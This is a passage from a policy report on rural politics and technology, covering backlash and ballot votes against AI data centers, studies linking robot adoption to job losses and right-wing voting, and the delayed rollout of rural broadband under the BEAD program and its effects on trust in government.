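States have been more hesitant. New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14, 2026. The order pauses permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while the state writes rules. Texas has also paused permits for large data centers, according to Annenberg. Maine considered a statewide moratorium, but its bill had not become law when New York acted. The issue may return there because the incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. In August, though, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and state lawmakers generally wary of following New York.

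It's unclear how much construction local opposition has stopped. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that 2.3 gigawatts of capacity have been delayed, compared with the 38 gigawatts the industry expects to open in 2027. The National Security Institute says public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. Both may be right, because a ban delays nothing in a county where nobody has proposed a data center, and a developer facing angry hearings may give up before any ban passes. Clark and Halsey cite Heatmap's count of 25 such cancellations in 2025, up from six in 2024. Amazon, for example, dropped a project in Tucson after residents objected to its water use.

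Clark and Halsey nevertheless argue that waiting for a grid connection is a bigger threat to large operators than opposition is, because these operators would rather expand their existing campuses than look for new sites. They wrote this in February, before most of the moratoriums, and opponents have organized quickly since then. The Spokesman-Review reports that the number of grassroots groups fighting data centers doubled in a year to nearly 400. Miquel Vila, who tracks these groups for the research firm 10a Labs, says developers used to treat opposition as a possibility and now have to expect it.

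### Data centers at the ballot box

The first electoral warning came in Georgia in November 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices. Data centers and power bills also featured in that month's elections in Virginia and New Jersey. Fortune (2025) cautioned that no exit polls showed whether people had voted on the issue.

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of them. Granville, Urbana and other towns banned data centers outright, while Sunbury, Defiance and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. In one Wisconsin community, any development costing more than $450 million will now need voters' approval.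 The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for industrial projects in general, so the result was hardly an endorsement of data centers.

Opponents presumably pushed for many of these votes in places where they expected to win, so their record of 40 out of 41 overstates how well they would do in a national referendum. But opponents weren't behind every measure. In Illinois and New Jersey, voters turned down advisory questions that favored data centers, and a community in Nevada rejected a proposal to allow them in one area. The margins also resemble the polls. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026, *Tech Policy Press*) lists several Ohio towns where the restrictions passed with more than 70% of the vote.

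Opposition also extended beyond small towns in Ohio. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to anger over utility bills and pollution and to a years-long campaign by Black environmental organizers.

The results for candidates are harder to interpret, because voters were also angry about prices and the Trump administration, and Ruddock herself notes that single issues rarely decide such races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats took control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996. The winning Democratic candidates for governor in Texas and Georgia had both called for pauses. In Ruddock's judgment, the industry got little for the millions spent by a network of groups linked to Leading the Future, a political fund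 backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Party explains less about conflict over data centers than about most issues. Texas Democrats used data centers against a Republican governor, while in Michigan a Republican campaigned at a site the Democratic governor had courted. In both cases, the challengers ran against whoever was in office when the projects arrived.

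### The case for building them

Supporters' first argument is that data centers bring in money. Clark and Halsey describe counties where property tax revenue is falling and officials see a data center as a way to replace it, sometimes on the site of a closed paper mill or smelter. President Trump makes the same argument more bluntly, complaining, according to TechRadar, that communities that block projects are choosing poverty over server farms that generate "tremendous amounts of money". Tax revenue can be a bigger local gain than permanent jobs.

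In Gallup's follow-up questions, 55% of people who favored a local data center cited jobs, the most common reason, and 13% cited tax revenue. Construction can employ many people for a few years, and even a modest permanent staff matters in a small place. Cardinal News gives the example of Google's project in Botetourt County, where there has been talk of 300 jobs.

Supporters of data centers who cite competition with China are asking towns to accept local burdens for a national benefit. Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, compares data centers to the highways that made the car useful, and says a country can't lead in AI while opposing the infrastructure AI depends on. If he is right that computing power determines which country leads in AI, hundreds of local refusals could add up to a serious national loss.

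A township that turns away one data center still benefits from whatever lead the country gains from the others, so its residents can accept Castro's argument and vote no anyway. Many don't accept it. Annenberg found that the share of people who expect AI to hurt the United States in its competition with China is 38 points larger than the share who expect it to help. The Rainey Center, a policy group, tested eight arguments for data centers on voters and found that the arguments about taxes and jobs persuaded more people than the one about China.

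Even the economic case for data centers has to overcome many people's preference for leaving land undeveloped. When ITIF's pollsters asked people to imagine nearby land with no other viable use, 49% said they would rather leave it empty and 33% said they would put a data center on it.

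## What did factory automation do to politics in the places it hit?

Regions whose industries installed the most robots moved toward nationalist politicians in both the United States and Western Europe, usually by a percentage point or two. Robots are the best-studied recent case of a technology that raised productivity while eliminating jobs in particular places, so they offer some guide to what AI might do. But few voters blamed robots, and most AI-exposed jobs are in a different kind of place from those robots hit.

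### How economists measured the damage

Most later work builds on the method Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used to study the United States in *Robots and Jobs*. They define an industrial robot as a machine that works without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. American firms added about one such robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, and carmakers use 38% of them.

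In theory, robots could raise or lower employment. They take over tasks that people used to do, but they also make production cheaper, which can lead firms to expand and hire people for the remaining tasks.

Comparing towns that have many robots with towns that have few wouldn't settle the matter, because a firm may buy robots for local reasons, such as a boom in orders or a dispute with its union. Acemoglu and Restrepo got around this with a shift-share design. For each of 19 industries, they calculated how many robots per thousand workers firms in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden had added, beyond what growing output would have required. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, so their purchases reflect what the technology could do in an industry and not what was happening in Michigan. The researchers then weighted each industry by its share of local jobs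 in 1970, before robots spread. They did this for 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs in 1970 × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any, a zone with 10% of its jobs in car plants would have an exposure of 2, and a zone with 1% would have 0.2.

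Acemoglu and Restrepo then compared how employment and wages changed after 1990 in zones with high and low exposure. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure. In the invented example, employment would fall about 0.7 percentage points more in the car-making zone than in the other, and wages about 1.4 percentage points more.

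These figures imply that each robot eliminated six to seven jobs in its zone. If six in ten people work, a thousand workers come from a population of about 1,700, and 0.39% of 1,700 is 6.6. Some of those jobs were in shops and construction firms, which lost business when factory workers had less to spend. MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* reports that the Michigan cities of Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw were the most affected.

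The national loss was smaller, at 3.3 jobs per robot, because people everywhere benefit from cheaper goods and the profits. That estimate depends on a model of how zones trade with each other, so it is less certain than the local one. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs, well under 1% of American employment. Robots did serious harm in a few places and had little effect in most others.

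The design works only if places that specialized in robot-heavy industries weren't also suffering from something else. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this and found that the most exposed zones had not been falling behind between 1970 and 1990, and that their results held when they excluded the car industry. Spending on computers and other equipment had no similar effect on jobs.

A statistical doubt remains about all shift-share studies. Detroit and Lansing have similar industries, so they tend to experience the same economic shocks and are not fully independent observations. Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales showed in 2019 that the usual margins of error in such designs can be far too narrow. When they assigned industries random, meaningless shocks, standard tests found a "significant" effect in up to 55% of cases instead of the expected 5%. The robot estimates could still be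 right, but they are probably less precise than they look.

### Fewer losses in Germany and Italy

Studies that applied similar methods to Europe got mixed results. In Germany, which has many more robots per worker than the United States, *Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues) found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs but that job growth elsewhere, mostly in business services, offset the losses. In Italy, which has Europe's second-largest stock of robots, *Robots and Employment* (Dottori, 2020) found no harmful effect on employment. A 2018 study of six European countries by Chiacchio and colleagues did find local job losses.

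Stable total employment can hide large shifts among workers. In Germany, managers and highly skilled workers gained, other workers' earnings fell, and fewer manufacturing jobs opened up for people entering the labor market. A 20-year-old in a car town might never get the kind of job his father had, even though the local employment rate hasn't changed.

### The 2016 presidential election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots had helped elect Donald Trump. They calculated how much each commuting zone's exposure to robots rose between 2011 and 2015. They compared this with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties between the 2012 and 2016 elections. The average county moved 5.9 points toward the Republicans.

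In the raw data, counties swung 2.0 points further for each new robot per thousand workers. The figure fell to 1.0 after adjusting for local unemployment, age, race and education, and to 0.5 after also adjusting for industry and trade and comparing counties only within the same state.

The preferred estimate, 1.3 points, uses each zone's industries in 1980 to predict its later exposure to robots, which should remove the influence of recent local events. A second version, based on robot adoption in Europe, was much less reliable. With the full set of controls, it gave 6.8 points, but the margin of error was wide enough to include zero.

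By Frey and colleagues' calculation, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would all have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had hardly risen before the election, and she would have won the Electoral College by 278 to 260. The last column of the table rescales their results to the 0.5-point estimate.

| State | Trump's actual margin | With 95% less new robot exposure, at 1.3 points per robot | The same, at 0.5 points per robot |
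|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | +0.22% | −3.75% | about −1.4% |
| Wisconsin | +0.76% | −0.26% | about +0.3% |
| Pennsylvania | +0.72% | −0.01% | about +0.4% |

With the smaller estimate, only Michigan changes hands and Trump still wins, 290 to 248. With the larger one, Clinton wins, but only by carrying Pennsylvania by roughly 600 votes out of 6 million. Frey and colleagues argue that simple comparisons understate the effect of robots, which is a reason to prefer the larger estimate. But their main result, a Clinton victory, holds only if that estimate is almost exactly right or too low.

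Robots may not explain all of the swing to Trump in Michigan's car towns, where they are concentrated. Romney had opposed the federal rescue of the carmakers, which probably cost him votes there, so part of the swing may have been Republican voters coming back. Comparing counties within one state only partly solves this problem.

### The radical right in Western Europe

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. It measured each region's exposure to new robots over the two years before an election, using robot adoption in other countries to filter out local causes. It compared districts only with others voting in the same national election, so a popular leader or a national recession couldn't distort the result.

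A typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) raised the vote for radical-right parties by 1.8 percentage points, nearly a third of their 5.7% average. Without the filter, the effect was about 0.8 points. The researchers expected this smaller estimate, because firms buy robots in good times, when voters may be more content with mainstream parties.

Comparing districts can't show how much of the radical right's overall rise came from robots. If automation made voters everywhere a little more nationalist, the differences between districts wouldn't reflect it, nor would they reflect a national party's growth for other reasons.

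Anelli and colleagues also studied individuals. They estimated which jobs each of about 98,000 survey respondents would probably have held in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region, because current jobs can hide the effects of automation. A man who loses a job in a car plant and becomes a janitor, for example, now has an occupation that robots don't threaten. The researchers measured exposure by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast robots were spreading in the country. One standard deviation more exposure made a person 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right, or 1.3 points more likely when the researchers rated occupations by what workers themselves expected from new technology instead of by expert scores.

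This measure is built from age, sex and education, which is a weakness because these are linked to nationalist voting for reasons unrelated to robots. When the researchers adjusted for people's occupational class, basic values and views on gay rights, the effect on radical-right voting fell by about a quarter. They point out that economic distress may itself change people's values, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), covers 13 countries and warns that regional averages can hide distress because winners and losers live in the same towns.

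Their findings on attitudes are more directly relevant to legitimacy than the voting results. People more exposed to robots were less satisfied with the government and with how democracy works in their country, and felt less able to influence politics.

### The comparison with Chinese imports

Economists had already used nearly the same method to study trade. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured how much each US commuting zone depended on industries that faced growing competition from China. They used Chinese exports to other rich countries to filter out import growth caused by conditions in the US. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

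With Kaveh Majlesi, they later calculated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Clinton in 2016 if imports from China had grown half as fast. Frey and colleagues attribute Trump's wins in the same three states to robots.

Both calculations can be correct. Fewer than 78,000 votes in the three states decided the election, so anything that moved about one voter in a hundred there could have changed the result, including a different candidate or different events in the final week. Counterfactuals like these show that a cause was large enough to matter in a very close race, but not that it mattered more than other causes.

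Robots and Chinese imports seem to have had separate effects. Robots went mainly into car plants, while Chinese goods undercut industries such as textiles. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that manufacturing industries that added more robots tended to face less growth in Chinese imports, with a correlation of −0.39. Frey and colleagues' estimate rose only slightly, from 1.16 to 1.24, when they adjusted for Chinese imports, offshoring and routine work.

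The effects of automation and trade are harder to separate inside a single firm. If a manufacturer installs robots because cheap imports are squeezing its profits, the job losses will show up in the statistics as an effect of the robots, even though trade led to them.

Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition led to the decline of entire industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots are usually successful and growing. In principle, their success leaves money to help the people who lose out. Yet he found that voters reacted to import competition and automation in much the same way.

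### Why the votes went to the right

Lost income is the simplest explanation for the shift, but it does not fully explain how people voted. Europeans with more exposure to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract, more likely to say their household income was too low, and more afraid of losing their jobs. Lost income should help parties that promise redistribution, but Anelli and colleagues found no gain for the left. Voters moved away from parties that favor free trade, on both the left and the right, and toward the protectionist right, while the protectionist left made no statistically significant gain.

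Lost status could explain that pattern better. A man without a degree who goes from a job in a car plant to one in a fast-food restaurant loses a respected place in his town, even if a welfare payment makes up the difference in pay. Anelli and colleagues cite research by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, who found that less educated men felt their standing in society had fallen between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who rated their own standing lower were more likely to support the radical right. Parties that promise to restore a traditional way of life offer such men something that a larger unemployment check does not.

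Local decline is another possible explanation. As good jobs concentrate in big cities, people elsewhere may conclude that their region has been abandoned and that nobody in power speaks for it. This resembles place resentment, and it could affect people whose own jobs are secure, such as a teacher in a town where the factory has cut jobs.

Changes in parties and unions probably also played a part. Mainstream left parties moved toward the center on economics, and unions, which had connected factory workers to those parties, lost members as factories automated. Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that he suspects the decline of unions partly explains why distress turned voters to the right. He also described automation as only one of many causes of the change.

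The results fit lost status and local decline slightly better than lost income alone, because the political effect appears across a group of countries that includes Germany, where robots did not reduce total employment. But the studies have not measured how much each contributes.

### Blaming trade and immigration

In early 19th-century Britain, the Luddites smashed power looms, and the government sent 12,000 troops against them. Frey and colleagues cite evidence that the rural riots of the 1830s were about 50% more likely in places that had adopted threshing machines.

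In a national survey from the 2016 election, only three of 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. *Misattributed blame?* (Wu, 2021) used the same survey to test whether workers were blaming the wrong thing. Wu matched about 2,650 respondents' descriptions of their jobs to expert estimates of how easily machines could do those jobs.

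Workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free-trade agreements. The link was roughly half as strong after Wu adjusted for education, income, party, attitudes to other ethnic groups and local conditions. It also held among workers in services that can't move abroad, who had no obvious reason to fear imports.

Wu suggests several reasons for the mismatch. People like the convenience of technology, and only about 7% of Americans in a 2011 survey thought more emphasis on technology would be bad. The news covers plants moving to Mexico, but companies install robots out of public view. Politicians can promise a wall or a tariff, but they have no equally simple remedy for rising productivity.

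The evidence for misplaced blame is only suggestive. Wu's measure is a forecast of future automation, but four-fifths of Americans expected their own jobs to still exist in 50 years, so it is unclear how the threat could make workers anxious enough to blame foreigners. People in jobs at risk of automation may dislike globalization because their work is insecure and badly paid. Workers whose jobs were already highly automated were friendlier to free trade, perhaps because they were the ones who had kept their jobs.

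People may also recognize the effect of machines when asked directly. In a 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% of out-of-work Americans of prime working age said technology replacing jobs was a reason, slightly more than the 32% who named jobs going overseas.

Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) model economic nationalists as having mixed feelings about automation, because domestic machines eliminate jobs but make the country more self-sufficient, while imports eliminate jobs and make it less so. A voter who understood exactly why jobs were lost could therefore still want a tariff without wanting to restrict automation. In an experiment that fits this view, by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, people demanded more protection after a trade shock than after another shock that eliminated the same number of jobs (described in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Perceptions of US Labor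 Market Trends*).

Correcting misinformation about automation may not change people's views on policy. Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested this in three experiments described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). She told people about the jobs that automation could eliminate, then asked for their views on policy. The information made them see automation as a bigger threat, but they remained just as opposed to immigration and trade. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) adds that they were no more willing to support policies that would prepare workers for new technology. Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Trump.

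A few paragraphs in a survey are a weak test of whether people will change views they have held for years, and losing a job is a far stronger experience than reading about it. Still, her results are evidence that better explanations would not redirect the anger.

Other experiments have changed policy views, though not on trade. In one, reported in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills, which agrees with Zhang's finding that the threat doesn't make retraining more popular. By contrast, *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people in Spain who worried about technology wanted the government to slow it down, but showed little extra demand for compensation. Most respondents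 thought new technology at work was a good thing.

These studies reach different conclusions about whether worried workers want money or slower automation. The difference matters for frontier AI policy because a government could use taxes to get money to workers, but could slow the pace only by restraining the technology itself.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The largest difference is geographic. Robots hit factory regions such as southeastern Michigan, while the jobs most exposed to AI are in big cities and well-off suburbs that mostly vote Democratic. Muro and colleagues found that the swing states of Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 states most exposed to AI, while Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, also swing states, are only moderately exposed. So if AI caused a similar shock, it would start in different places, among voters with different politics.

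AI also affects different workers than robots did. Robots mostly replaced men without degrees in routine manual jobs, a group already moving toward the nationalist right. The workers most exposed to AI are more often graduates or women in clerical jobs. The European results therefore give little reason to expect that a laid-off programmer in Seattle will vote for a radical-right party.

AI could even move politics leftward. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, an experiment with 1,041 British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly assigned some participants to use generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel their jobs were at greater risk, but it improved their opinion of the technology and increased their support for progressive social policy. Muro and colleagues cite American research suggesting that AI adoption creates local jobs, attracts educated workers and benefits Democrats.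 Neither study involves people who have lost a job to AI, so both are better evidence about the political effects of exposure to AI than about the effects of losing work to it.

Misplaced blame is also less likely with AI, or at least likely to take another form. Hardly anyone mentioned robots in 2016, but AI is now a subject of election campaigns, lawsuits and local ballots. Well-known companies make it, and people can vote against the data centers it runs in. Some voters may therefore blame AI for layoffs or higher electricity bills that have other causes.

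For rural areas, the robot studies are most useful for what they suggest about status and local decline. A farm county with a new data center won't lose many jobs to AI, so the method that found the robot effect would give it a low exposure score and predict little political change. But people there could become resentful without losing jobs if they come to believe that the cities get the benefits while they get the power lines. The robot studies can't show whether that would happen, because they measure how job losses affect votes.

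The places most exposed to automation could also change. Anelli and colleagues note that mobile robots can do a growing range of manual work, including in logistics, transport, construction and mining. Today's AI exposure scores mostly measure what chatbots can do with text and code. If AI-controlled machines become cheap enough for warehouses, trucks and mines, the places hit by the first robots would face a second round of automation, and rural areas that score low on exposure today would also be affected.

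## What happened when broadband reached rural areas late?

Rural Americans got high-speed internet at home several years after city residents did, and people in the most remote places were still waiting in late 2026 for connections that Congress funded in 2021. Rural areas lost out on broadband because companies stayed away. Robots, by contrast, harmed the places where companies installed them. When fast internet arrived, it tended to lower people's confidence in government, most of all in rural areas.

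### Why companies left sparse areas unserved

The cost of a line depends on its length, and the revenue depends on how many customers live along it. *E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) puts the cost of burying a kilometer of fiber-optic cable in Germany at €80,000. That is €1,600 per home if 50 homes stand along the kilometer, and €40,000 per home if there are only two.

Michigan's current plans show the same problem in dollars. According to *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next* (Clark, 2026), the state will use $917 million of federal money and $558 million from internet providers to connect 197,964 homes and businesses, or about $7,450 each. Suppose a provider earns $30 a month, or $360 a year, from each customer after running costs. If it borrowed the full $7,450 at 8%, the interest alone would be almost $600 a year, so it could never repay the loan.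 With the federal grant, it has to borrow only about $2,800 per customer. The interest falls to about $225 a year, and it can repay the loan in 13 years.

Broadband reached rural areas late partly because of distance, but also because companies prefer to build where people are richer, younger and better educated, as Falck and colleagues point out. Fewer providers operate in rural areas, according to Pew Research Center, so rural people who can get a connection have less choice.

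### The gap, then and now

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) tracks the share of adults who subscribe to home broadband, by type of community.

| | Urban | Suburban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home broadband, December 2005 | 41% | 40% | 23% |
| Home broadband, November 2016 | 73% | 76% | 63% |
| Home broadband, 2026 | 75% | 84% | 72% |
| Smartphone but no home broadband, 2026 | 20% | 11% | 20% |

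The urban–rural gap in broadband adoption has shrunk from 18 points to 3, but the rural delay has grown. Rural areas took about three years to reach the level that cities had in late 2005. They passed 70% only in 2021, about eight years after cities reached it. They still trail the suburbs by 12 points. Pew changed from phone interviews to web and mail surveys in 2023, so small differences between the earlier and later figures don't mean much.

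A person can lack broadband because no company offers it or because they can't or won't pay for it. A rancher may have the money but no line, while a family in a city apartment may have three companies to choose from but not enough money. Pew's survey counts both as non-subscribers, but building a line would help only the rancher.

The federal Affordable Connectivity Program took $30 a month off the internet bills of about 23 million low-income households until its money ran out in mid-2024 and Congress didn't renew it. Telecompetitor's *Youngest, poorest Americans most likely not to have home internet* reports that 54% of people with household incomes under $30,000 had home broadband in 2025, down from 57% a year earlier, a drop small enough to be chance. The share of this group relying on a smartphone alone rose from 31% to 34%, but fell to 29% by 2026. So the lapse probably didn't push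 large numbers of people offline for good, though these figures don't measure what families gave up to keep paying.

Affordability also affects whether anyone builds broadband lines. In the Michigan example, if only half the households along the line subscribe, the company earns $180 a year per home but owes $225 in interest, so it loses money even with the federal grant.

### The $42.45 billion program

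The infrastructure law of November 2021 created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program to pay for lines that companies wouldn't build on their own. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divides the money among 56 states and territories, which choose the providers. It told each state its share in June 2023.

In June 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency dropped the program's preference for fiber, told states to favor the cheapest bids, and made every state cancel its provisional awards and start again. Michigan had already run a full selection round with 392 applications.

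A reasonable argument for the change was that satellite service costs much less to provide. Michigan's satellite awards come to about $36 million for roughly 24,000 locations, or $1,500 each, compared with about $5,000 of federal money for each of the others. But fiber is faster and easier to upgrade, and the satellite awards run until 2040, so the decision could shape these places' internet service for a long time. East Germany had a similar problem after the state telephone company gave about 11% of the population a fiber network in the 1990s. The network was state of the art at the time, but Falck and colleagues explain that it turned out to be incompatible with the technology that later brought broadband to the rest of the country.

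The agency approved the last state plan, Illinois's, on August 25, 2026, almost five years after the law passed. Together the plans would spend $18.2 billion to reach 3.79 million locations, 63% of them by fiber and 22% by satellite, according to *With all BEAD Plans Approved* (Neenan, 2026). Some states, such as Oregon (85%), can spend most of their original allocation on building networks, but Nebraska can spend only 11%.

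Construction had begun in several states by the fall of 2026, but most of the 3.79 million locations were almost certainly still waiting for service. Michigan signed its first contracts in late August, with 17 of its 29 chosen providers, and each contract gives the provider four years to substantially finish the work. Some homes could therefore be connected in 2030, nine years after Congress voted for it.

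More than $21 billion of the program's money has no approved use. In June 2026, the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised lawmakers guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). States were still waiting for it at the end of September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). Michigan is considering AI infrastructure as one use for its leftover funds of about $640 million.

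The agency has also opened another round for homes that the first one missed. Each state can get no more than the average cost of its earlier locations multiplied by the number of new ones (Keith, 2026, *BEAD Enters Cleanup Phase With More Broadband Gaps to Fill*). If that average is $4,800, a state with 1,000 missed homes can get $4.8 million, even if a fiber line to each would cost $15,000. The average includes the cheap satellite connections, while the missed homes are often the most expensive to reach.

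### Who could correct the map

A home qualifies for the program only if the Federal Communications Commission's coverage map shows that it lacks adequate service. Internet providers supply most of the information for the map. The commission's older maps treated a whole census block as served if a provider could reach a single home in it, and a rural block can cover many square miles. Since 2022 the map has listed individual buildings, which is a big improvement, but the lists still change a lot. In Illinois, updated maps showed that many locations in the draft plan already had service or didn't belong on the list, and the number due to get satellite service fell by more than half.

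States asked for public comment on their plans, and the 2021 law let local governments, nonprofits and internet providers challenge the list of eligible locations. Residents who thought the map was wrong about their own home generally had to persuade one of those groups to challenge it, or raise it with the commission themselves. The 2025 rewrite then threw out the awards made after this consultation.

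The new round leaves less room for argument. Carol Mattey, a former official at the commission, told a webinar that providers will be able to challenge locations they believe already have service, and that there will be no rebuttal round. States received their lists in November and have about three months to collect and settle the challenges (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). The lack of a rebuttal weakens throughput legitimacy because providers, which have an interest in keeping competitors out, get a say that households may not.

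There is little direct evidence that these disputes lowered rural trust in government, though they easily could have, because a family without service can see when an official map is wrong. But rural hopes for the country had risen considerably when the American Communities Project ran its 2025 survey, just after the agency had made every state start over. Any damage from the broadband delay was too small to show next to the effect of a new president whom most of these voters had supported.

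### The electric cooperatives of the 1930s

Electricity had also reached rural America late. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten city homes had power but only about one farm in ten did, because utilities judged the lines too expensive for so few customers. The Rural Electrification Administration, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1935, lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed. The members owned the lines and elected the board. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, and more than nine in ten did by the mid-1950s.

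Rural electrification took about 20 years, including a world war, but construction was well under way within five years, while BEAD was still signing contracts at that stage. Farmers signed up their neighbors, chose the people in charge and kept a vote afterward, while most people waiting for broadband can only check whether their address is on a list. The cooperatives still exist, and some are now building broadband. Midwest Energy & Communications, a Michigan cooperative, will get $60 million from BEAD to bury 2,726 miles of fiber.

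### What a connection does to politics

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) is the largest study of how internet access affects trust in government. 3G was the first mobile network fast enough for people to browse freely and watch videos on their phones. The researchers combined maps of its spread with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

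"3G Internet and Confidence in Government" compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. If confidence in the government falls after 2010 in a region that got 3G that year, but holds steady in a region that didn't get it until 2014, the network is a plausible cause. In the typical region, coverage spread to another 39% of the population over the decade, and this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower it by about 6 points.

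Several checks support the result. Confidence didn't begin to fall before 3G arrived. Lightning causes power surges and makes networks more expensive to run, so regions with many strikes got 3G later for reasons unrelated to politics. An analysis based on this difference gave the same result. 3G had no effect on confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet.

The effect was stronger among rural residents everywhere, and in Europe and Asia it appeared only among them. It was also stronger among people with less money and education. Perhaps city residents already had other ways of learning about their government's failings.

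Much of the lost confidence seems to have been deserved. 3G lowered approval only where governments didn't censor the internet, and real corruption cases damaged a government's reputation more in regions with coverage. In the few countries with the least corruption, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval rose with 3G. If people trusted a corrupt government because they didn't know about the corruption, learning of it lowered the government's descriptive legitimacy, but its normative legitimacy was already weak. Guriev and colleagues couldn't test how much false stories contributed to the loss of confidence, but they cite Brazil's 2018 election as a case where such stories spread widely on phones.

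Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, the typical expansion of 3G coverage also reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Turnout fell by 2 points, but the researchers found that this doesn't explain the whole shift, so some voters must have switched parties.

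In the United States, Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017), in *The Hostile Audience*, studied hostility between the parties rather than distrust of government. To separate the effect of broadband from that of politics, they used differences in state laws on how far towns can charge or restrict companies that lay cable on public land. These laws affected access to broadband but weren't related to a state's ideology, income or governor's party. They combined the laws with two large election surveys, from 2004 and 2008, and measured hostility by how much better people rated their own party's presidential candidate than the other's.

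Slow internet may have slightly limited polarization in some rural places. Lelkes and colleagues estimate that partisan hostility, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have been about 0.67 instead of 0.65 if every state had adopted the most permissive broadband laws. Lelkes told VOA that polarization rose by about 15 points in that period, so broadband explains only a small part of it. Broadband probably increased hostility by exposing people to more partisan news, since people with broadband visited partisan news sites about twice as much as people with dial-up. The state laws predict the number of providers only weakly, but a second method based on how hilly a county is gave a similar, slightly smaller estimate. Combining the methods, Lelkes and colleagues estimate that hostility was about 4 points lower in counties with the fewest providers than in those with the most.

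Falck and colleagues used the German telephone network as a cleaner natural experiment. Early broadband ran over copper phone wires and stopped working about 4,200 meters from the exchange. Engineers had chosen where to put West German exchanges in the 1960s, when distance didn't matter for phone calls, so it was largely luck whether a village later fell inside the limit. The researchers compared 3,333 small municipalities with others connected to the same exchange.

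Going from no broadband to availability in every household would lower turnout by about 3.5 percentage points. Availability was only 14 points lower in villages beyond the distance limit for broadband than in those within it, so their turnout differed by about half a point. People with broadband watched less television, which had been the main source of national political news, and spent more time on entertainment. No party gained systematically, and broadband had no effect on turnout in East Germany.

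A simple comparison of places with and without broadband would have shown almost no effect on turnout, because companies had built first where people were more likely to vote anyway. The German results probably differ from the later European results on populists because the German data end in 2008, before most people read about politics on phones and social media.

### Being last and being connected

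People who get a technology last may reasonably conclude that the government has neglected them, which is one of the complaints behind place resentment. But the evidence that the delay itself changes politics is weaker than the history suggests. If waiting made people distrust the government and getting connected restored their trust, confidence in government should have risen when 3G arrived, but Guriev and colleagues found that it fell. Either the resentment was small or the connection came too late to undo it. Most people also got 3G from private companies that had promised nothing, so waiting for it may have caused less anger than waiting for a program that Congress announced in 2021.

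The arrival of 3G lowered trust in government by about the same amount throughout the decade, so the drop wasn't mainly caused by resentment in the places that had waited longest. A government that connects its last villages quickly and fairly could still lose their trust.

Broadband reached rural areas late, but AI mostly hasn't. Chatbots are available to anyone with a connection on the day they come out, and 95% of rural adults use the internet. Rural people are no more likely than city residents to depend on a phone alone for internet access. Weak access therefore can't explain much of the urban–rural gap in AI use. The exceptions are the homes still on BEAD's lists, where AI is late because broadband is.

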